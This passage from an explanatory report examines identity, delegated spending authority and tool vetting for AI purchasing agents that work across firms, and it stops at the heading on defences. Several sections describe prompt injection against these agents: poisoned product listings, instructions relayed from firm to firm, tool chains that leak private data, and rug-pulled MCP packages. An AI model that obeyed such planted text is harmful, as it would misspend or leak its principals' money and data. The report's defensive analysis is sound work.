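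The simulation ran in a single process on shared infrastructure, so no signature crossed a network. Nguyen and Husain say that a real deployment would have to send the signature and certificate and check the receiving agent at every hop between organisations, and give each organisation its own log. It would also have to put the expiry date inside the signed part of the certificate, because the prototype stores the date outside it, where an attacker might extend it. The prototype also lacks a way to share which certificates have been revoked, and hardware that can detect false reports from a compromised machine. Nguyen and Husain have released a software package that supports some of this, but their results come from the simulation. They still want trials with organisations that run their own systems.

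### Old standards or new systems

Some of the cryptography in this test is decades old, which bears on a dispute about how to build agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to adapt existing standards, including SPIFFE, OAuth (which issues access tokens), OpenID Connect (which adds proof of who logged in) and SCIM (which creates and removes accounts across systems). MCP already relies on OAuth.

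The case for this approach is that many agent security problems are familiar. NIST's August post describes people sharing their passwords with agents, developers issuing keys that last for years, and firms granting far more access than a task needs. Existing standards can reduce all three problems, and companies already have staff who know those standards. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) likewise shows companies how to extend their identity systems rather than replace them.

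Critics reply that company identity systems work best where one administrator is in charge. In a comment on NIST's post, the security firm Hushmesh argues that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the company that runs it, including those of its operators and key management. A supplier that accepts the buyer's certificate therefore relies on things it cannot see, and these dependencies grow as more firms join the chain. Hushmesh wants a new foundation that uses cryptography to link agents, people and organisations so that others can check these dependencies. Raskar and colleagues similarly object that an ordinary web certificate proves that a firm controls a domain but provides no information about an agent's code or behaviour.

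Hushmesh sells its own alternative, and new identifiers alone would not reveal a careless administrator, but its objection exposes a gap in NIST's plan. Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside enterprises and leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase, which is where the supplier most needs help.

The two camps also overlap. SpruceID (2026), which builds software for verifiable credentials, told NIST that identity systems like its own can be adapted for agents. A firm can use ordinary certificates with its regular partners and accept outside credentials from newcomers, so a buyer that trades only with approved suppliers has little reason to wait for the dispute to end.

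### Where the standards stand

None of the main standards bodies has finished a complete system for agents that cross company boundaries. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST followed it on 27 October with ten principles, published in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, then a practice guide with worked examples.

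The IETF's WIMSE group is extending workload identity to programs that run across several systems. Its formats for credentials and proof tokens, which Nguyen and Husain use in their package, were still drafts in 2026. Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, was also still at work in October, according to *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026).

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has a community group on AI identity. In March, the group's threat-modelling subgroup told NIST that users and agents expect finer control than today's identity systems provide. OpenID Foundation (2026) calls that layer "still maturing".

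The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is at an earlier stage. Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks* reports that the ITU has created a focus group on trust and identity and scheduled the group's first meeting for November 2026 in Paris. The group plans to develop reference designs and ways to assess agents continuously.

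Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports, citing the *South China Morning Post*, that China has its first national standard on connecting AI agents. The standard has seven parts and includes a unified system for managing the agents' identities. A supplier outside China would still have to decide whether to accept identities from that system.

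Supporters of decentralised identity have their own specification, MCP-I, for agents that use MCP. Its developers gave it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026, according to *AI Identity* (2026). But *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared public usage data from November and found that a simpler method, Web Bot Auth, had the most downloads among the identity projects. Edwards runs two companies in the field and belongs to the foundation, so he had little reason to favour this result. He considers identity and delegation the least settled parts of agent technology. Downloads don't measure how many firms use a method in real purchases, but they do suggest that a buyer should avoid tying its whole system to one design.

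### After the credential passes

The buyer's agent can pass all five checks with its genuine key and certificate even if a poisoned product description has manipulated it into ordering from a particular supplier at any price. In Nguyen and Husain's test, all four layers together stopped prompt injection about as often as no defence did, and the rate without any defence ranged from 0% on two models to 93% on another. *AI Identity* notes that none of the credential systems it surveys can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or manipulated. A badly built agent is no easier to spot, because an agent that misreads delivery dates can still have a correct certificate.

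The second check also fails if the supplier doesn't know the issuer. This can happen when a new buyer runs its own certificate authority, even if it runs it well. The supplier then needs an issuer that both sides accept, such as a marketplace, a bank or an industry body. Raskar and colleagues propose that issuers vouch for one another across separate groups, so that a supplier could accept an unfamiliar issuer if a familiar one vouched for it. The supplier wouldn't have to vet every issuer itself, but it would depend on one issuer's judgement of another.

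The supplier should also find out what the issuer checked. If a thief registers a company whose name differs from the buyer's by one letter, an issuer that checks only the company register can correctly confirm that the thief's company exists. The supplier is safer if it compares the registration number and delivery address with details it obtained independently, perhaps by phoning the buyer before the first large order.

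Even if the supplier has correctly identified the company and the agent, it doesn't know what the agent may buy. The same certificate would be valid whether the employee had approved $20,000 for monitors or only asked for a list of prices.

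## Passing limited authority along the chain

The buyer has to give its agent authority for this one purchase, so that the supplier can see what the agent may buy. Many firms would find it easier to give the agent a general purchasing key, but that creates a problem programmers have known about since the 1980s.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. Customers of a commercial computer service could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and tell it which file should receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system directory where it kept usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills with debugging output. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system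 checked only the compiler's permissions.

The compiler had authority from both its owner and its customer, but it could not specify which it was using for a particular write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and grants the right to use it. To choose an output file, a customer would have to give the compiler a capability for that file, and no customer had one for the billing file.

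An agent with a broad credential can become a "confused deputy", using its authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose a buyer's agent has a key that lets it order anything up to $50,000 from any approved supplier. An intern who is only allowed to look up prices asks the agent to get forty monitors by Friday, and it orders them. The supplier receives a valid key and ships the monitors. Surapani and colleagues argue that firms should check authority at every tool call, including whose authority the agent is using and for what task. They treat prompt injection as a variant of this problem, in which text on a product page leads the agent to use an employee's authority.

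### One grant, step by step

A single-task token serves much the same purpose as Hardy's capability. The next table shows how the employee's grant is passed along during the monitor purchase.

| Who delegates | To whom | Where the grant is valid | Task | Up to | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | The buyer's purchasing agent | The buyer's own systems | Find and order forty monitors | $20,000 | Friday, 5 p.m. |
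| The purchasing agent | A search sub-agent | The catalogue firm | Search for monitors | $0 | Ten minutes after issue |
| The buyer's token system, for the employee | The purchasing agent | The supplier | Order forty monitors on the signed quote | $18,000 | Friday, 5 p.m. |
| The purchasing agent | The payment firm | The payment firm | Pay the supplier for that order, once | $18,000 | Five minutes after the order |

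If somebody at the catalogue firm copies the search token, they can search for monitors for a few minutes but can't order any. The supplier can't use its order token to draw money from the payment firm.

The grants follow the rule of attenuation: authority cannot grow as it is handed on. *Bounded Agents* (2026) computes each new grant as the overlap between what the parent may do and what the child's role allows. If the purchasing agent may search and order, and a sub-agent's role covers searching and paying, the sub-agent may only search. Ordinary software has to do this calculation, because a manipulated model that wrote its own grants could request more authority.

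### Carrying the grant to another firm

OAuth token exchange, an Internet standard from 2020, lets software trade one token for another. The purchasing agent's software sends the employee's token and the agent's own token to the buyer's authorisation server, and requests a new token that allows only catalogue searches. The server applies its rules and returns a signed token that names the employee, the agent acting for the employee, and the catalogue firm as the recipient. The catalogue firm can verify the token with the server's public key.

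If the agent exchanges the token again to get one for a sub-agent, the new token can also list the earlier agents. Under the standard, this history is for information only, and the recipient must base its decision on the current agent. The standard also doesn't require each new token to be narrower than the last. Whether it is narrower depends on the server's rules, which the catalogue firm can't see.

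The Identity Assertion Authorization Grant, which the IETF has been developing and the identity company Okta offers as Cross App Access, extends token exchange across two companies. The buyer's login service signs a short-lived statement, addressed to the catalogue firm's server, that names the employee and the software making the request. The catalogue firm's server checks the statement and issues a token under its own rules. This works if the catalogue firm already accepts the buyer's company logins, which a supplier that has never dealt with the buyer does not. The grant was also designed to control access to applications, so the two firms would have to agree separately on how to express a spending limit.

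The holder of an attenuating token can narrow the authority it grants without going back to the issuer. *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for delegation across MCP and A2A, uses Biscuit, an existing token format of this kind. The holder adds a signed block of conditions, such as "search only" or "at most 50 cents", and the recipient accepts a request only if it meets the conditions in every block. Nobody can remove or loosen an earlier block without breaking the signatures. The recipient can check the whole chain offline with the first issuer's public key.

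The supplier can also read the earlier blocks, so a $20,000 ceiling in the first one would reveal the buyer's negotiating position. The buyer here avoids this by starting a fresh token at $18,000, but its own system must then be running when the agents reach a deal.

*INTERSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes signing an upper limit on an agent's powers at each of four stages, from the agent's developer to its running session. A careless change to a firm's policy then could not widen those powers beyond what an earlier stage had signed. The paper presents a design and leaves performance tests to later papers. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that create other agents, includes proofs that each agent's permissions stay within those of the first agent in the tree, apart from access to the code branches and messages of the agents in between. These proofs cover the system's own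 software, so another firm would still need evidence that the buyer was running it.

### Signed payment mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out a way to tie a person's approval to a particular order and its payment. Applied to the monitors, with the payment firm also holding the buyer's payment details, it works as follows:

1. The employee signs "open" mandates on a trusted screen that doesn't involve a language model. They contain limits on what the agent may buy and pay, and the agent's public key.
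2. The supplier signs a checkout for forty monitors at $18,000.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for the order and the payment, both linked to the supplier's checkout by its hash.
4. The payment firm checks the payment mandate against the employee's limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The supplier checks that the hash matches its own checkout and that the order meets the employee's limits on what to buy. It then starts the payment.

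The supplier and the payment firm each return a signed receipt. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can show which terms each party saw. The amount limit is in the payment mandate, so the supplier can verify the order without learning the $20,000 ceiling. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. It also requires deterministic code to do the checking, because the agent itself is a potential attacker.

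The supplier can verify that the order matches what the employee signed, but this doesn't show that the firm had authorised the employee to spend $18,000. AP2 also allows an agent provider on a trusted list to sign instead of the employee. The supplier then has only the provider's account of what the employee wanted.

One of AP2's rules depends on the agent, the least trusted party in the protocol, to follow it. After presenting an open mandate, the agent may not present another until it has received a rejection, so that it can't approve several orders under one approval. If a faulty agent ignores this rule and presents the same mandate to two suppliers, the mandate could pass both suppliers' checks. The payment firm might notice if it handled both payments.

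Verifiable Intent uses a similar method. The agent signs two documents, one giving the payment network the final payment details and the other giving the merchant the final order. Each contains a matching reference to the other and is valid for about five minutes. AgentLair (2026), a vendor's blog, describes a chain of authority from the bank to the user to the agent. The payment network can check this chain, while the merchant needs only the part about the order.

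*x401*, a draft protocol from the digital identity company Proof, lets a website demand a credential before it carries out a request. The supplier's server could ask for one showing that the caller represents a registered company. The agent gets the credential from the buyer's digital wallet and repeats the request. The server then checks the credential's issuer and expiry date, and whether the response answers this particular demand.

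Proof claims that x401 combines identity with authorisation, according to Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization*. But the draft makes it optional to prove delegation or to tie the credential to a particular agent. A supplier that asks only for proof of company membership learns nothing about the $18,000. It would also have to demand a signed mandate and handle the payment through another protocol. Help Net Security reports that Proof plans to submit x401 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. FARIGATE, which makes software for checking AP2 mandates, notes that AP2 has already been submitted there.

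The next table compares what the last firm in the chain gets from each method.

| Method | What the last firm can verify | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | The buyer's server issued this token for this employee, agent and recipient | That the server's rules narrowed the authority properly |
| Cross-company identity grant | The buyer's login service vouches for the employee and the calling software | That the employee may place the order |
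| Attenuating token | Each holder could add limits but not remove any | That the first limit was right and is still current |
| AP2 mandate | The order or payment matches the signed limits | That the agent has not used the open mandate elsewhere |
| Verifiable Intent | The network can trace the payment to the user's authority, and the merchant can check the order | That the user's limits are still current |
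| x401 | An accepted issuer vouches for the requested claim | That the buyer approved this order, unless the firm also demands a mandate |

### Proving each hand-over afterwards

The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. But the buyer might hand the ordering to an outside procurement service, whose agent then deals with the supplier. If the order goes wrong, the supplier will want proof that the buyer delegated the ordering. Liu and Yu (2026) tested ways to provide such proof in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*.

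In their system, each firm runs software outside the language model that signs a record of what its agent released. The record contains a hash of the output, a link to the previous record, the record's position in the chain, an expiry time and a random number to reveal reuse. Liu and Yu compare three ways to link the records:

- In a *signed linked list*, the receiving firm includes a hash of the previous record and signs.
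- In a *Merkle chain*, the receiving firm signs a hash that covers all the earlier records in the chain.
- In a *co-signed graph*, the firm that hands over the task and the firm that receives it both sign the link.

The checks depend on four assumptions. Each firm's software must sign what its agent actually released, and each firm must keep its key secret. The register of participating firms must exclude impostors, and the checking software must apply the rules correctly. Liu and Yu treat everything else as potentially hostile, including the agents, tools and network. A valid record therefore shows only what an agent released.

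Liu and Yu tested five kinds of tampering. An attacker might insert a record with no real parent, remove one from the middle and join the ends, move one in from another chain, or change an early record after later ones had linked to it. An attacker might also give a parent more children than it allowed, which the checker can detect only by counting the children. With all keys kept secret, Liu and Yu made 27,000 altered chains across the three designs, and the checker accepted none. They treat this as a test of their code, since a successful attack would have required a programming mistake or broken cryptography.

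Linking the records exposes deletions that separate signatures would not. If the procurement service used a reseller and the records were only signed separately, somebody could delete the reseller's record and the remaining signatures would all still be valid. Each record's signed position also exposes a shortened chain, because a record signed as fourth can't be valid at the end of a chain of three. Liu and Yu built this position check into the system but don't list simple truncation as a separate class in the 27,000 tests.

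The designs differ when a thief steals a key. Here the buyer delegates to the procurement service.

| Stolen key | What the thief attempts | Linked list or Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service's | Claim that the buyer delegated a task to it | Accepted | Rejected |
| The buyer's | Change the buyer's record after the service has linked to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| Either firm's | Rewrite the later records inside that firm | Accepted | Accepted |
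| Both firms' | Invent a delegation between them | Accepted | Accepted |

The first row is the main result. With one signature per link, a thief who has the service's key can attach an order to any of the buyer's records they can see. Requiring the buyer's signature prevents this. It doesn't help if the thief uses the buyer's key to delegate a new task to an honest service, which would sign in good faith.

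Liu and Yu also ran a small workflow with real A2A and MCP calls and a local language model. Thirty tasks took an average of 813 milliseconds with co-signing and 771 without records. The simpler linked list averaged 826, so much of the difference is probably random variation. In a separate test on three cloud machines, creating the records took under 4 milliseconds and full checking about 5. The larger drawback is that the buyer's signing service must be online for every delegation to another firm. If the service rejects the request or doesn't respond in time, the delegation fails.

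No independent companies took part, and the prototype can't stop someone from showing the same record to two different checkers. It also doesn't enforce spending rules, so a supplier could receive a complete chain with both signatures for an order that exceeds the buyer's current limit.

### A limit that changed during the negotiation

An agent can act on outdated authority even if nobody steals a key. In a hypothetical server purchase described by Reid and colleagues, the agent checked its authority only once, so it missed a cut in its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000.

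The monitor purchase could fail in the same way. Suppose the agents agree on a price of $18,000 on Tuesday, and the buyer's system issues a token that is valid until Friday. On Wednesday the finance department cuts the spending limit to $10,000, and on Thursday the agent places the order. The supplier finds a genuine signature, an unexpired token and a sum within the token's limit. It has no access to the buyer's finance system, so it cannot tell that the spending limit has changed.

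A short expiry time reduces the delay. If the token lasts ten minutes, the agent has to get a new one on Thursday, and the buyer's system should refuse. This works only if the system looks up the current limit each time it issues a token, instead of relying on Tuesday's out-of-date approval. The buyer also has to keep the system running whenever its agent may order. A very short token may expire while the supplier's staff are reviewing a large order, but the supplier can avoid this problem by recording that the token was valid when the order arrived.

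The supplier can check more directly by asking the buyer, just before accepting the order, whether the token is still valid. The buyer's system then compares the $18,000 with the current limit. Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents also exchange a structured statement of the terms at this point, so that their principals can catch a misunderstanding. Checking with the buyer requires another message, and the supplier can't safely accept the order while the buyer's status service is down.

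Even then, finance could change the limit a second after the check. The buyer and supplier can agree that a positive answer reserves the money for, say, two minutes, and that later changes apply only to later orders. A clearance period, which Reid and colleagues also suggest, leaves time to cancel a mistake but delays delivery of every correct order.

A check on an agent's authority has to use the rule that currently applies. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in office tasks, includes a supervisor who asks an accounts agent to register a payment of 86,400 and approve it if it is within the supervisor's limit. The policy table, the first file an agent would open, gives a limit of 100,000. A later notice cuts the limit to 50,000 from 15 October, four days before the request. The agent should therefore register the payment and refer the approval to the finance manager. An agent that rereads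 the old table at the last moment still gets the answer wrong, so firms should keep the current limit in one place and have ordinary software read it.

Facts other than spending limits can also change. An individual draft at the IETF would let a mandate include conditions that must hold when the agent acts, such as that the paying account still has enough money.

### Two agents within their limits

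Suppose the buyer later approves $15,000 for office furniture and gives the work to two sub-agents, one for chairs and one for desks. Each receives a token for up to $10,000. The first spends $9,000 and the second $8,500. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they spend $17,500, which is $2,500 more than the buyer approved.

Attenuation can't catch this because it compares each child with its parent. Both tokens pass:

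$10,000 ≤ $15,000.

Keeping within the total requires a different test, which adds up the tokens:

$10,000 + $10,000 ≤ $15,000,

and this is false. With ten sub-agents, the buyer could lose up to $100,000 on a $15,000 budget without a single invalid token. *AIP* explicitly treats its budget as a ceiling for each token and leaves total spending to the software that runs the agents. In their review of 89 sources on agent authorisation, Surapani and colleagues name limits on totals as one of the two main unresolved gaps, along with enforcement while agents are running.

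The chair supplier and the desk supplier each see only their own order, and they have no reason to tell each other about their customers. If the sub-agents use different payment firms, neither firm sees the total. The buyer could add up the orders from its own records, but if the desk sub-agent belongs to an outside procurement service, the buyer may not learn about the desk order until the invoice arrives.

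Even a firm that sees every proposal can approve too much spending if two arrive at once. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), an agent has $5,000 of its monthly allowance left when two $4,000 proposals arrive at the same moment. If the system checks both before it records either, it approves $8,000. To prevent this, the system has to check and reserve the money in a single step, so that the first proposal leaves $1,000 and the second fails.

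### Keeping the total

One remedy is to divide the budget in advance. The buyer splits the full $15,000 equally between the chair and desk sub-agents, giving each $7,500. They don't need a shared counter while they shop, but the division may be wrong. If the chairs cost $9,000 and the desks $5,500, the purchase would fit within the total budget, but the chair sub-agent has to stop at $7,500. It then needs a way to ask for more, and the desk sub-agent needs a way to return what it hasn't spent.

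Several systems make it safe to divide a budget among agents inside one program or platform. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning budgets, uses the Rust programming language to reject code that spends the same budget twice. *Concordat* (2026) subtracts a sub-agent's share from the parent agent's budget when the parent delegates work. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent -$1,000 would have added $1,000 to the parent's budget. The developers fixed this in the next version. L3M refuses loans larger than the parent's remaining budget, but its proof about budgets covers only one batch of loans at a time.

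Dividing a budget becomes harder when the agents run on different machines. A sub-agent may send an order and crash before receiving a reply. If its replacement assumes the order failed and tries again, the buyer could pay for two sets of desks. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a method that moves money from the parent agent to the sub-agent in one indivisible step and doesn't refund it merely because the sub-agent has sent a request. This is cautious, but money can remain tied up until somebody finds out what happened to the order.

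The other remedy is a shared counter. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, a sub-agent's limits come out of its parent's remaining budget, and the system also charges every purchase to the parent. In the furniture example, the buyer could run the counter itself and reserve the exact price whenever it issues an order token. After the $9,000 chair order, only $6,000 remains, so the desk sub-agent can't get a token for $8,500. The suppliers don't need to see each other's orders, because each token has money set aside for it. Each supplier must still accept only tokens made out to it and use each one only once.

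A payment firm could also keep the count. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a total budget for an approval that the agent may use several times. To enforce that budget, the payment firm has to keep a record of earlier payments, and a second payment firm would start from zero unless the two shared their records. The buyer could send all payments through one firm, but that firm would learn about all the buyer's purchases, and a single outage there could stop them all.

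Stricter enforcement may also prevent agents from finishing legitimate work. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that narrows permissions and budgets with each delegation. The system intervened in 94.8% of events that broke its rules, and the agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. It was designed for a platform controlled by one firm, where the software can monitor every call. Companies that share only some of their records should not expect the same detection rate.

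The buyer can instead require a person to approve large or unusual orders. The person should approve the exact order, including the supplier and the price, so the agent can't change it afterwards. *Provable Authority* also keeps such approvals separate from the agent's standing limit. In its example, two people approve a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, but the old limits still apply to the agent's next payment.

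If each order takes five minutes to review, approving 200 a day takes nearly 17 hours of staff time, and people who approve hundreds of routine orders may stop reading them carefully. Two managers who each approve a furniture order without seeing the other's can overspend the $15,000 budget just as easily as two agents can, so the approval screen should show how much is left.

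## Checking another firm's tools and what they return

The buyer's agent can order the wrong monitors even if a spending limit stops it from paying more than $20,000. It chooses monitors based on what it reads, and much of that text comes from tools that other firms own.

### A service that is also a text

The catalogue firm's search tool takes a query and returns listings, like any online service. But the tool's text also goes into the language model's input, next to the employee's instructions. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) traces several kinds of flaw in MCP servers (the programs that offer tools over MCP) to this mixture. A language model might follow a stray sentence in a product listing that an ordinary purchasing program would ignore.

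The tool's description reaches the model first. It explains what the tool does and what input it needs, so it affects whether the agent uses the tool and what data it sends. The results come next and may contain text that the catalogue firm copied from hundreds of suppliers. Error messages can also influence the agent, though people rarely read them. If a search for monitors fails with a note that the delivery address is missing, the agent may send the address, even though the search doesn't need it.

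The model can't compare a tool's description with its code, because it never sees the code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the description and code inconsistent if the tool's real function differs from the stated one, or if running the tool has effects that the description leaves out. In their example, a weather tool also stores the city, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have meant no harm, but a catalogue tool that did the same could reveal the buyer's interest in forty monitors to firms the buyer had never heard of.

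### Before connecting a tool

The buyer should vet each tool before its agent first uses it, in five steps:

1. **Establish the owner.** The buyer gets the server's address or software package from the catalogue firm itself. Anyone can publish a tool under a similar name.
2. **Read the description.** A person reads everything the model will receive, including the notes on each input field. Warning signs include orders addressed to the model, mentions of other tools and requests for data that the task doesn't need.
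3. **List the permissions.** The list covers what the tool can read, change and send, and which credentials it needs. A package on the buyer's own machine often runs with the user's access to files, while a remote tool gets only what the agent sends it.
4. **Record a hash of the approved version.** The hash should cover the tool's name, description and input format. The buyer also records the server's address and, for a local tool, a hash of the package.
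5. **Test in isolation.** The buyer runs the tool with invented orders and dummy credentials, and notes which addresses it contacts. Some tests should fail on purpose, so that the error messages appear.

If the tool runs on the catalogue firm's machines, the last step shows only how the tool behaved that day. The buyer can't see what happens to a query after it arrives, so it needs a contract term on how the catalogue firm may use the data.

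Automatic scanners can help check local packages and open-source code, but they raise many false alarms. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned code for 14,353 servers in the public MCP registry, checked 294 of the warnings by hand, and found that only 56% were real. Warnings about software components without a fixed version were right 93% of the time, but warnings about inputs that an attacker could turn into commands were right only 17% of the time. A buyer can use such a scanner to decide what an engineer should look at, but shouldn't reject a tool on its warnings alone.

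### What surveys of public tools have found

Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which covers public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein sorted the tools by what they do but did not test their security. Over that period, tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein estimated use from downloads of 3,854 servers, and downloads don't show how often agents called the tools. About 90% of the downloads were for software development, so the figures are weak evidence about purchasing.

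*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines how an attacker could combine ordinary tools to leak private data. The next table compares its results with those of the three studies already mentioned that measured flaws.

| Study | Year | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2025 | 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers | 8.7% of tools and 27.2% of servers could play a part in a data leak |
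| Shi and colleagues | 2026 | 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers | 9.93% of tools did not match their descriptions |
| Padilla | 2026 | 414 live servers | 68 reportable flaws, and 91.8% of servers had no OAuth login |
| Kraishan | 2026 | Code for 14,353 servers | 11.1% had a high-severity warning, or about 7.6% after correcting for false alarms |

These percentages measure different things. Zhao and colleagues' figures measure opportunities for attack, since an email tool can play a part in a leak just because it sends email. Shi and colleagues used a language model to compare descriptions with code. They asked it once whether the two matched and once whether they differed, then used a further step to settle conflicts. Most of the mismatches they found concerned what the tool does, and descriptions often overstated it. An overstated description could waste an agent's time without exposing any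 data. A missing login may also be harmless if a catalogue is open to everyone, though the 68 flaws Padilla reported included ways to reach databases and internal systems.

The most common serious problem Kraishan found was a server left open to the network without adequate protection, which affected about 6.8% after correction. The scanner found no hidden instructions in any tool description, although it would have missed disguised ones. On this evidence, a buyer is more likely to meet a careless tool owner than a hostile one.

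Many of these servers are small projects. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star on GitHub, where users star projects they like. Popularity is a poor guide, since even among the most popular tenth of servers, 7.5% had a high-severity warning. A commercial catalogue may be better run.

### When an approved tool changes

Vetting covers the tool as it was on the day of the test. The owner can later turn a trusted tool against its users, which security researchers call a "rug pull". *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for more secure tool definitions, explains that MCP clients typically don't recheck a tool's full definition after a user approves it. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, clients also don't alert users when a definition changes.

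This happened with postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Postmark had not published it. The security firm Koi Security reported in *First Malicious MCP in the Wild* (2025) that the first fifteen versions worked as promised. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to the developer's server. Koi put downloads at about 1,500 a week and estimated that 300 organisations were using the package, but it did not have a count of stolen emails. The developer then withdrew the package, but this did not protect firms that had already installed it.

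A firm that had pinned version 1.0.15, by telling its software to run only that version, would have kept the harmless code. But it would also have missed any security fixes in later versions, so a firm that pins versions also needs a routine for reviewing updates.

Servers change often, though most changes are harmless. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51% had changed their registry description, package or web address, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

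Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found a much lower rate, with 11.9% of registry entries changing within 30 days. The two results are compatible because Kraishan counted changes over as much as eleven months and left out servers with only one version. Kraishan's 4,547 changed servers are 21% of the full registry, close to the 19% that Bharti found after 89 days.

Bharti also shows why a daily rate can mislead a firm about how quickly its approvals go out of date. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If every change affected a random server, the share that had changed after a month would be

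1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%,

which is three times the measured figure. In fact a small group of servers changes again and again. It might seem sensible to watch only that group, but rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, with regular sweeps of the whole catalogue.

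Both studies looked at registry entries, which don't include the tool definitions that the model reads. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools themselves and found that later versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%.

A buyer with a dozen tools can check them all before each session. Ordinary software fetches every definition, computes its hash and compares the hash with the approved one. If they differ, the software suspends the tool and shows a person the old and new text side by side. A corrected spelling may take a minute to approve, but a tool with a new host or permission should go through all five steps again. The reviewer should compare the new text with the last version that went through a full review, because several small changes can add up to a harmful one.

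Even this misses some changes, because the owner of a remote tool can alter how it works without changing its definition or version number. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same queries to tools on 16 servers for 77 days. Seven tools began to give different answers, although no server reported a new version. Some of these changes may be innocent, since a live catalogue returns different results when stock changes.

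The buyer can therefore save a few test queries whose answers shouldn't change, such as the screen size of a discontinued monitor, and repeat them before relying on the tool. In *ProbeID*'s simulated rug pull, a similar check at the time of use cut corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. The buyer should vary the queries, because a hostile owner who recognised them could answer them correctly and falsify the rest.

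### Limiting which tools work together

Vetting tools one at a time also misses what they can do together. Zhao and colleagues describe leaks that need one tool to bring in outside text, another to read private data, and a third to send data out. An instruction planted in the outside text can lead the agent to collect the private data and send it away, even if none of the tools is malicious.

Twenty tools form 1,140 groups of three, too many for anyone to review by hand. It is easier to label each tool with which of the three abilities it has, and use software to prevent any session from starting if it would combine all three.

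The monitor purchase seems to need all three, because the agent reads listings, knows the $20,000 ceiling and writes to suppliers. The buyer can split the work between two agents. A search agent reads the listings but has no access to the ceiling and can't contact suppliers. It returns a short table of monitors and prices to the purchasing agent, which never sees the listings. The purchasing agent still reads the supplier's messages, so the split removes only one route for planted text.

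### Prompt injection from one firm to the next

Planted text can pass through several honest firms. Suppose a dishonest seller puts an instruction to AI agents in a product listing. The catalogue firm copies the listing, and the buyer's agent repeats the instruction in a message to a supplier. The supplier's agent receives it from a known customer, with a valid signature, although nobody at the buyer's firm wrote the words or meant them as an instruction.

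The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that a single injection could spread through a whole network in this way, because one agent's output becomes another's input. Whether it does depends on how many agents pass it on. If each affected agent's messages reach ten others and 5% of those repeat the instruction, each case leads to

10 × 0.05 = 0.5

new cases on average, and the spread soon dies out. At 20%, each case leads to two more and the number of affected agents keeps growing. A firm can lower either number, by limiting whom its agent writes to or by keeping outside text out of its messages.

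The institute supports its warning with a count of 506 prompt injection attacks in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count comes from *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026), which analysed 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January 2026 and found that 506, or 2.6%, contained instructions aimed at agents that read them. One account wrote 60 of these posts, nearly all of them duplicates.

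Riegler and Gautam counted attempts but didn't measure how many agents obeyed, so their count can't support the claim in their report's summary that manipulation between agents is "effective". The agents also didn't necessarily start the manipulation. Riegler explains in *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, an article from Simula, the Norwegian laboratory where both researchers work, that the worst manipulators had instructions to behave that way. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a later and larger collection, contains 9,247 injection posts. These numbers show that people will try such attacks once agents read each other's text, but they don't measure how often attacks occur in business purchases, where an agent usually reads text from far fewer strangers.

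### Defences and what they cost

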